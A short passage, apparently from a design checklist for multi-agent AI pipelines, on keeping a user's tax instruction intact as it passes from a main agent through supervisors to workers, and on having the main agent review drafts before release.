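5. Can workers see the original wording? The tax rule should go into a fixed field that supervisors forward unchanged, with a label that identifies it as the user's instruction. A worker who finds the field blank should ask.

6. Does each parent check what its children received? Asking them to repeat the rule would cut flips to 1.2% per hop, under the same assumptions as before, and each worker would be right 97.6% of the time. The chance that all 25 quotes are right would still be only 69%.

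7. Who can release the result? Workers should produce drafts without permission to send them. The main agent still has the user's instruction, so it can compare every draft with it and return the wrong ones before any quote goes out.
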